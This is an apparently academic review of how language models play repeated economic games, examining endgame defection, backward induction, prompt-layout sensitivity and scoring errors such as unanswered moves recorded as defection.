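GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 5 of its 378 ninth rounds and 2 of its tenth rounds. Because its ninth-round cooperation rate was already close to zero, its endgame effect could not have exceeded 1.3 percentage points. With this floor effect, the score would be much the same whether or not the model took account of the last round.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a more interesting case. It cooperated in 32 of its 616 eighth rounds, 34 of its ninth and 6 of its tenth. Affonso describes the unconditional defectors as playing without regard to the position of the round, but this model gave up most of what little cooperation it had exactly at the end. An endgame effect of −4.6 makes the change look trivial. Dividing by the starting level brings it out:

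share of cooperation lost = (round 9 rate − round 10 rate) ÷ (round 9 rate)

By this measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 82 per cent of its cooperation, compared with 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 97 per cent for GPT-4.1, 47 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 13 per cent for Opus 4.5. The ratio is unreliable for models that cooperated in only a handful of games to begin with, such as GPT-5 Nano.

A player who carried backward induction all the way through would also defect from the first round. GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" about three times as often in its reasoning as Opus 4.6 did. It may have applied the textbook solution to the whole game, or it may have defected in each round because the payoff was higher, without considering the end of the game.

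### Cut-offs and sample sizes

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in round 10 about as completely as Gemini 3 Pro did, but they don't meet the definition of a strategic exploiter because they cooperated in fewer than half of their ninth rounds. GPT-4.1 missed narrowly, cooperating in 32 of 68 ninth rounds when it needed 35. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 and needed 31. The round 9 rate depends so much on the partner programs that a different set could easily have swapped the classifications of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

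The paper gives conflicting sample sizes, and its range of 7 to 20 games per model is almost certainly a mistake. That range appears in the note on the endgame analysis, which also gives a total of 7,668 games over 25 models, but 20 games for every model would total only 500. The table of cooperation rates lists between 56 and 616 games per model, and these counts add up to exactly 7,668. They also match the percentages. For example, the 56.9 per cent for Opus 4.6 is 41 of 72 games, and no result from 7 games would give that percentage.

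The endgame effect of +1.4 for Opus 4.6 amounts to one game out of 72 (41 against 40). Each game has nine responses to a partner's previous move but only one final round, so last-round rates are much less certain than reciprocity scores. If the games are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 in round 10 is 45 to 68 per cent, so its place just above the 50 per cent cut-off is uncertain. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is 0 to 6 per cent, so the difference between the two models is secure.

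### A recalled rule or a chain of reasoning?

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in both rounds 8 and 9, but never in the final round. Its choice clearly depended on whether the round was the last. Backward induction leads to defection in the last round and then, by the same reasoning, in round 9, but the model showed no sign of taking that second step.

The model may have stopped cooperating in the last round because it worked out that defecting only then earns the most points against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and several of its partners followed rules of this kind. It might equally have recalled the familiar advice to defect in the last round, without working anything out. Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round 9 and about strategy and defection in round 10. But a model that is about to defect will tend to write about defecting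 whether it has reasoned or remembered, so the change in vocabulary does little to show which it did.

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) disguised the game to try to tell whether models recognise it or run a learned strategy. When the last round was known, one leading model had an endgame effect of about 0.89, where positive values mean more defection. The effect fell to exactly 0 when the same game had no name and neutral labels for the actions. Liu concludes that the model had recognised the prisoner's dilemma and was not running a learned strategy.

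That explanation can't cover all models, because the Gemini models still stopped cooperating in round 10 when Affonso used neutral letters and a description that didn't name the game, though they could have recognised it from its well-known payoffs. Liu's comparison also rests on only three repetitions, and an effect of 0 can mean either cooperation to the end or defection throughout. A model could also recognise the game and still reason about its next move.

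### Endings that differ only in wording

If models compute from the structure of a game, two descriptions of the same ending should lead to the same play. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared two kinds of ending in a prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts gave a fixed length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds. Others gave a chance of 0, 50 or 75 per cent that another round would follow, which produces the same average lengths. These are the cooperation rates over all rounds for six models, next to those from an earlier experiment with people:

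| Average number of rounds | Models, fixed length | Models, random ending | People, fixed length | People, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 33.3% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 37.8% | 21.4% | 37.6% |

The two endings in the first row describe the same game, since a game with no chance of another round lasts exactly one round. People cooperated about equally often under both descriptions, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a response to wording about the future.

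The models behind this average differed widely, however. Claude 3.5 rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent and Claude 3.7 from 25 to 62.5 per cent. The other four models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, averaged about 9 per cent under both descriptions, so the two Claude models accounted for nearly all of the gap. For those two at least, the kind of ending mentioned in the prompt affected behaviour even when it changed nothing about the game.

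### A model that ignored the round number

Level-k theory describes how many steps ahead people think. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) proposes that language models in general retrieve one level that their training has attached to a type of game and keep to it, without revising their expectations or reasoning back from the end of the game.

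The test used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a public-goods game, four players each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. One version of the prompt described a game of ten rounds, and another described a game with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

Each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. By the formula from the section on contracts, cooperation can last if players value the next round at least (44 − 32) ÷ (44 − 20) = 0.5 times as much as the current one. Under the random ending, the chance of another round is 80 per cent, well above that threshold, so self-interested players can in theory keep contributing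 everything. In theory, they contribute nothing if they know the game will last ten rounds.

The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more under the random ending, depending on how much randomness its settings allowed. The random version would last only five rounds on average, so a longer expected game can't explain the difference. Smaller models contributed about the same in both versions.

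The larger model reacted to the type of horizon but not to its position within the game. When the prompt added that this was the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. A floor effect could not have hidden a drop, because the model was still giving about 8 of its 20 tokens in the final round of the main experiment. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the average trend was slightly upward for models of every size.

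Several features of the prompts make this weaker evidence against round-by-round reasoning than it seems:

- The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out a calculation before answering.
- The ordinary prompt had no round counter, and a model could find the current round only by counting the entries in the history.
- The sample prompt for the last-round test announces ten rounds, lists two past rounds and then declares the current one final.
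- The neutral instructions set no goal of earning the most tokens, so a model had no particular reason to stop contributing.

A model that gives the same number under these conditions may be unable to reason back from the end, or it may have had no opportunity or reason to.

Teo suggests that the last-round defection in Affonso's study reflects an ability that only models above 32 billion parameters have. Size could matter, but Affonso's results don't line up well with it. Opus 4.6 kept cooperating at the end, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much cheaper model, had cooperated only a little and then mostly stopped. A model may also be able to reason backwards from the last round and still not defect.

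### Collapse or gradual decline?

In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues reported that cooperation collapsed near the end of a public-goods game for three agents. The prompt included the information missing from Teo's: the current round, the total of ten rounds and the goal of maximising one's own payoff. Each agent could contribute 10 points or nothing, and the software multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared it equally. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, with six to ten runs for each.

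Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and fell over the ten rounds, in some conditions most steeply near the start. A low rate in round 10 may therefore be the end of a long decline rather than a response to the last round. People's contributions in such games also shrink gradually, as players who would match others' contributions grow disappointed. To find an endgame effect, researchers would have to compare the change from round 9 to round 10 with the changes between earlier rounds.

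Huynh and colleagues investigate the endgame with a figure that plots mismatch, which is how often the three agents chose different actions. Mismatch is zero if all three contribute and also if none does, so it doesn't measure defection. It fell towards the end, which shows that the agents increasingly acted alike, but only the separate cooperation curves show that they converged on keeping their points.

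The instructions also complicate the result. The experimenters told some agents that they were selfish and others that they were cooperative. The selfish agents contributed in at most about 2 per cent of rounds, so nearly all of any drop in cooperation had to come from the cooperative ones, some of which kept contributing until late in the game. The incentive to stop also varied. With a multiplier of 2.9, a contribution of 10 points returns 9.67 to the contributor, so defecting gains a third of a point, compared with 6.33 points when the multiplier is 1.1. A last-round drop would therefore mean different things in these two games.

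Agents can also reduce their cooperation too gradually for the usual score to detect. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price for all. The agents' written reasoning referred to the number of rounds left. Yao and colleagues summarise this reasoning with a formula in which the weight an agent gives to other firms' profits is proportional to the number of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game without provocation, the weight falls from 0.9 in round 2 to 0.1 in round 10.

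If two equal firms each earn their own output times (12 − total output), and each cares only about its own profit plus θ times the other's, each produces 12 ÷ (3 + θ). As θ fades steadily, each firm's output rises from 3.08 in round 2 to 3.75 in round 9 and 3.87 in round 10. Comparing only the last two rounds would capture just 0.12 of this rise. Yao and colleagues call the agents' reasoning backward induction, but under full backward induction, self-interested firms would each produce 4 in every round. A steadily fading weight is more like a rule of thumb that the future matters less as fewer rounds remain.

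### Changing the length and the counter

All the endgame rates in Affonso's study come from ten-round games with a round counter, so they fit several explanations equally well. Games of different lengths, with and without a counter, would separate them. Here is when a model would start to defect against a partner that had cooperated so far:

| How the model decides | 10 rounds, with counter | 20 rounds, with counter | 10 rounds, total stated but no counter |
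|---|---|---|---|
| Defects when the counter reaches the total | Round 10 | Round 20 | Never |
| Associates round 10 with the end | Round 10 | Round 10 | Round 10, if it counts the history |
| Works out that nothing follows the last round | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 10, if it counts the history |
| Reasons three steps back from the end | Round 8 | Round 18 | Round 8, if it counts the history |
| Pays no attention to the end | Never | Never | Never |

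The first and third rows differ only when the counter is missing, and only if the model can count the rounds in its history. An experimenter could check that ability by asking the model which round it is playing. This comparison doesn't work for games that hide the total number of rounds, such as those of Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

Changing the partner's strategy would test whether a model takes a second step of reasoning. Suppose the prompt says that the partner plays tit-for-tat through round 9 and defects in round 10 whatever happens. The best reply is then to start defecting in round 9. A model that reasons from its partner's plan will do this, while one that has only learned to defect in the last round will still wait for round 10.

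Researchers can also look for learning across games, as Selten and Stoecker did with their students. Jung and colleagues built this test into their SODE benchmark, in which five agents meet in pairs for ten-round matches over a series of episodes and see anonymous totals of past cooperation and defection. If the first defection comes in an earlier round from one episode to the next, as it often does among experienced human players, the models are adapting to what others do near the end.

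Researchers can remove the effect of the partner by fixing the history and changing only what the model is told about the future. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave models identical records of past play, with instructions that described either a final round or a possible further one. The models' choices differed between the two, and retaliation can't explain the difference because the partner's past behaviour was the same in both cases. The same test with the records from Affonso's ninth rounds would show how much of each model's last-round rate is a response to the end of the game.

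## A corrected study: missing answers recorded as defection

The software that records moves can also make cooperation appear to fall towards the end of a game, if it records missing answers as defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, reported that the cooperation rate of Kimi K2, a reasoning model from Moonshot, fell from 77 per cent at the start of a repeated prisoner's dilemma to 5 per cent at the end. They interpreted the decline as well-timed strategic defection. They later checked the raw transcripts, found that the model had mostly given no answer, and withdrew the result in a corrected version.

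### Running out of room to answer

Seven models played one another and copies of themselves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a chance to exchange messages before each move. The software limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counted towards the limit. Kimi K2 often used all its tokens before giving an action. The software then received an empty reply and recorded defection, its default action.

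This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, or 78 per cent. Missing answers also became more common as the game went on. Across all seven models, 82 of 1,600 moves (5 per cent) were missing in rounds 1 and 2, compared with 603 of 4,000 (15 per cent) in rounds 11 to 15. This is probably because the history in the prompt gets longer every round, which gives a reasoning model more to think through before it answers.

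If all these missing answers were Kimi K2's, they account for its apparent drop in cooperation. The model had 128 moves to make in each round, so it would have left 82 of 256 answers empty at the start (32 per cent) and 603 of 640 at the end (94 per cent). Because missing answers were recorded as defection, its recorded cooperation rate at the end could not have exceeded 6 per cent, whatever it would have chosen.

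The same fault had the opposite effect on Kimi K2's results in another of the study's games, in which players could bluff about a number they held. Kimi K2 looked almost perfectly honest because 99.5 per cent of its replies were empty and the default move used in their place counted as not bluffing. GPT-5-mini, with 86 per cent of its replies missing in that game, also seemed to bluff rarely. In a third game, two players tried to say the same word. The software treated stray text from unfinished replies as answers, and "word" became the second most common word on which pairs appeared to agree.

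Kimi K2's successor, K2.5, left no replies empty in the bluffing game. Comparing the two models' scores would therefore have made K2.5's ability to finish within the limit look like a change in strategy.

### Checking each move

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now check the reply behind every recorded move. A move is valid if the model returned an answer from which the software could read an action, and missing if the record holds only the fallback. They then calculate cooperation from the valid moves alone:

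valid cooperation rate = (valid moves that are cooperative) ÷ (valid moves)

If every missing answer goes down as a defection, the recorded rate is lower by a predictable amount:

recorded cooperation rate = valid cooperation rate × (1 − share of answers missing)

Recorded cooperation fell to 0.76 in the later rounds, but cooperation among valid answers stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 throughout. With 15 per cent of answers missing and recorded as defection, a cooperation rate of 0.89 among valid answers gives a recorded rate of 0.89 × 0.85 = 0.76. The missing answers are therefore enough to explain nearly all of the apparent fall.

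Leaving out the missing moves does not fully repair the data, because each false defection also went into the history that both players saw in the next round. If a partner retaliated, its move was valid, but it was responding to a defection that Kimi K2 had never chosen. The history also showed Kimi K2 defecting repeatedly, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. This may have caused some of the defections that made up 5 to 11 per cent of the valid answers.

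The valid answers may also be unrepresentative. Kimi K2 gave 422 of them, presumably in rounds where it reached a decision quickly. If it took longer to choose defection than cooperation, the long deliberations that ended in an empty reply would have led to defection more often than the short ones.

A cautious approach is to calculate the rate twice, counting every missing answer first as defection and then as cooperation. For all models in rounds 11 to 15, the rate lies between 0.76 and 0.91. For Kimi K2 over the whole game, the two figures are 78 percentage points apart, so we can learn almost nothing from these data about how it plays. Finding out would require new games with a higher token limit.

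Counting empty replies by model and round would have exposed the fault before any analysis. Experimenters can also test the software in advance with a dummy player that returns either C or nothing, so that any D in the record must come from the software. In their study of switching, Lorè and colleagues used a simpler check, repeating the analysis without the affected pairs.

### How the other models lost rating points

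The study rated the models with the Elo system, known from chess, in which a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. Every model started with a rating of 1,500, and the player with more points at the end of a game won it. Two models that cooperate in all 15 rounds score 45 points each and draw. If one model's answer goes missing in one of those rounds and the software records it as D, that model wins with 14 × 3 + 5 = 47 points to its partner's 14 × 3 = 42.

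A partner can restore the tie by defecting once in return while the other player cooperates. A partner that does not retaliate loses, so this rating penalises forgiveness. When the missing answers come late, the partner also has fewer rounds left to retaliate.

In the first release, Kimi K2 had a rating of 1,886 in the prisoner's dilemma, 320 points above the next model. Its false defections lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above another has an expected score of

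1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 116 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.66, and 144 points to 0.70. The distortion is therefore as large as the gap between two players of whom one wins about two games in three, although the lowered models had done nothing differently. It was also uneven by up to 28 points, more than the 6 points that separated Claude Haiku 4.5 from DeepSeek V3 in the first release.

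The study's measure of rationality had the same weakness. It assumes that a player chooses the action with the higher payoff more often the more rational it is. If the partner cooperates with probability x, defecting earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x points more than cooperating in that round, and the assumed chance of defecting is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(1 + x)))

Here λ is the rationality score, which is zero for a player that chooses at random. The formula treats each round separately and never puts the chance of defecting below 50 per cent. A model that cooperates in most rounds therefore scores about zero, as a random player would, and only a model recorded as mostly defecting can score higher. Six of the models scored 0.01 and Kimi K2 scored 1.10. The first release suggested that explicit step-by-step reasoning might set such a model apart, but Kimi K2's reasoning had in fact used up the space for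 its answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn this score too.

### What missing answers do to the three scores

Suppose a model cooperates whenever it answers, but a share q of its answers goes missing at random and the software records each of those as D. Against a partner that always cooperates, every false defection counts as exploitation, so the expected exploitation rate is q. The recorded actions are independent from round to round, so the expected switching rate is the chance level given earlier, with q as the share of defections:

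2q(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the model appears to exploit its partner in 20 per cent of rounds and to switch in 32 per cent of transitions, although it never chose to do either. Its rate of unprovoked defection is also 20 per cent, so conditioning on mutual cooperation does not reduce the error.

The final-round drop depends on when the answers go missing. If the missing share is q₉ in round 9 and q₁₀ in round 10, the recorded cooperation rates are 1 − q₉ and 1 − q₁₀, and the expected drop is q₁₀ − q₉. These are the expected scores over ten rounds for the same wholly cooperative model:

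| Missing answers | Exploitation rate | Switching rate | Final-round drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every round | 20% | 32% | 0 |
| Rising steadily from 2% to 38% | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |
| All in rounds 9 and 10, none before | 20% | 11% | 0 |
| All in round 10, none before | 10% | 11% | 1 |

The last row matches the record of a player that cooperates for nine rounds and then takes advantage of its partner. The third row looks like the record of a player that has carried backward induction one step further. A steady rise in missing answers, closer to what happened to Kimi K2, hardly affects the drop in cooperation between the last two rounds, but a graph of all ten rounds would show cooperation gradually declining.

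Partners that retaliate carry the error into later rounds. A tit-for-tat program copies each false defection one round later, usually when the model is cooperating again, so the program's own expected exploitation rate is 20 per cent. A grim trigger program stops cooperating for good after one missing answer. The chance that all nine answers before round 10 arrive is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, so in 87 per cent of games the program would be defecting by round 10.

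Choosing C as the fallback would make a model that fails to answer look generous, and it would hide real defections. Stopping the game at the first missing answer keeps false moves out of the history, but it removes more games from models that reason at length. Whichever rule the experimenter picks, readers need the number of missing answers for each model and round to judge how much the rule affects the results.

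### A last round that nobody knew about

The first release contained a separate error about the length of the games. It said that the software drew each length at random from 7 to 15 rounds and that the players knew the maximum. On that basis, it used backward induction to predict that players would defect in every round, and presented the observed cooperation rate of about 70 per cent as a departure from that prediction.

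Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt did not include a total or maximum number of rounds. The players could not reason backward from the last round because they did not know when it would come, so their cooperation did not contradict game theory.

The move counts show that every game ran for the full 15 rounds. Rounds 1 and 2 contain 1,600 moves and rounds 11 to 15 contain 4,000, which is 800 a round in both cases. If game lengths had been spread evenly from 7 to 15 rounds, only five games in nine would have reached round 11 and one in nine round 15, so rounds 11 to 15 would have contained about 1,333 moves. Counting moves by round would therefore have shown that the description was wrong, and searching the saved prompts for any mention of the total number of rounds would have shown that the players did not know it.

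The first release also named Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model with the strongest endgame defection. The difference in cooperation between rounds 14 and 15 is not an endgame score, because to the players round 15 was just another numbered round. Retaliation, a message, missing answers or chance could cause a fall in cooperation there, just as they could between rounds 8 and 9.

Cooperation in round 15 of every game would also be uninformative, because the model might still defect whenever it knew a round was the last. To measure endgame behavior, the experimenters would have to rerun the games with the total number of rounds in the prompt. Keeping the total hidden in some games would provide a useful comparison, since behavior that appears in round 15 of both versions cannot be a response to knowing when the game ends.

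### One persona in three layouts

Even with every answer valid and the horizon stated, the scores may depend on details of the prompt that experimenters regard as interchangeable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, and in their fuller follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, varied three such details in ten-round games, with 30 runs for each condition:

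- The persona, a short description of the agent's character, appeared as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In each case it told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and stay competitive.
- The game's description used standard terms, moral ones ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk.
- The history of earlier rounds appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

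The prompts told players that the game had ten rounds, so an endgame score would at least have a meaning here. These are the largest differences in cooperation that each change produced, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other:

| Model | Persona layout | Description of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
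| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's 9.0 points and all the figures for the history except GPT-5.2's could be due to chance, but the effects of the persona layout could not. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the prose persona and in 23.0 per cent with the bulleted one. The earlier paper put the effect on DeepSeek at about 1 point because it compared only prose with bullets. DeepSeek's 7.7 points come from comparing prose with the table.

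The prose persona ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and table versions contain a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". This difference could explain why Gemini's cooperation fell by about 36 points with both the list and the table. But it cannot explain why GPT-5.2's cooperation was 74 points higher with the table than with the list, because those two versions share nearly all their wording.

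Some of the game descriptions are not equivalent either. The risk version calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier". With these payoffs, defection is the safer choice, because a cooperator can get 0 points in a round while a defector always gets at least 1. A model's choices under this description may therefore be a response to false information about the game.

GPT-5.2's cooperation also seems to depend on which neutral description of the game it receives, a difference the comparisons don't list. The moral description raised its cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard one, so its rate under the standard description was at most 80.7 per cent. In the persona experiment, the same prose persona with another neutral description produced 98.2 per cent cooperation, at least 17 points higher.

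Both papers record defection when a reply is still unreadable after one retry. Ye and colleagues call this fallback conservative because it avoids dropping failed games, but it can only lower a cooperation rate, so it is not conservative for that measure. Cooperation was 98.2 per cent under the prose persona, so at most 1.8 per cent of the moves there can have been fallbacks. For the table version, the limit is 3 per cent. Fallbacks could make up a larger share of the moves under the bulleted list, where cooperation was low, but all three versions asked for the answer in the same format, so there is no obvious reason for the list to make replies unreadable. A count of fallbacks in each condition would show whether they contributed to the low rate.

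### When two models play each other

A change in one agent's behaviour may grow when its partner reacts to it. To measure this, *The Butterfly Effect* compares the shift in cooperation between two copies of a model with the average size of the shift against four programs: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a random player. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Prose to list, against programs | Prose to list, two copies | Prose to table, against programs | Prose to table, two copies |
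|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Play between two copies of a model amplified the effect of switching from prose to a list in three of the four models and weakened it in DeepSeek. It amplified the effect of switching from prose to a table only in Gemini, strongly weakened it in GPT-5.2 and Claude, and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek. It amplified the effect of changing the history format only in Gemini, in two of six comparisons, and weakened it in all six for Claude. Interaction can therefore make a model's scores more or less sensitive to the prompt, and the result for one pair of layouts does not reliably predict the result for another.

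GPT-5.2's results are odd. Against the program that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points a round more with the persona written as a table than with the persona written as prose. Defecting against this partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The model must therefore have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with the prose. With the list, it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, so it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds.

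| Persona layout | Exploitation rate against always cooperate | Cooperation between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0% | 98% |
| List | 27% | 23% |
| Table | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 never exploits an unconditional cooperator when given the prose persona but always does when given the table, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which one they used. With the table, it must have defected in round 1, before it could have learned that its partner was harmless. Yet it cooperates almost fully with a copy of itself when both are given the table.

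Another line of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Models playing against a program were told that the opponent "follows a fixed external policy", while those playing against a copy were told that the other agent was "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A model given the second description may expect the other player to choose as it does, in which case cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. Because the two settings differ in both the partner and what the model is told about the partner, the gap between them does not measure the effect of interaction alone. Running the same programs with the second description, or the copies with the first, would separate the effect of the partner from that of the description.

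A single study can check whether its results depend on the prompt by repeating the main comparison with at least one other layout and one other wording, using the same partners and the same number of runs. If a model's exploitation rate moves from 0 to 100 per cent, the score describes the model and prompt together, and a ranking of models based on one layout may change with another.
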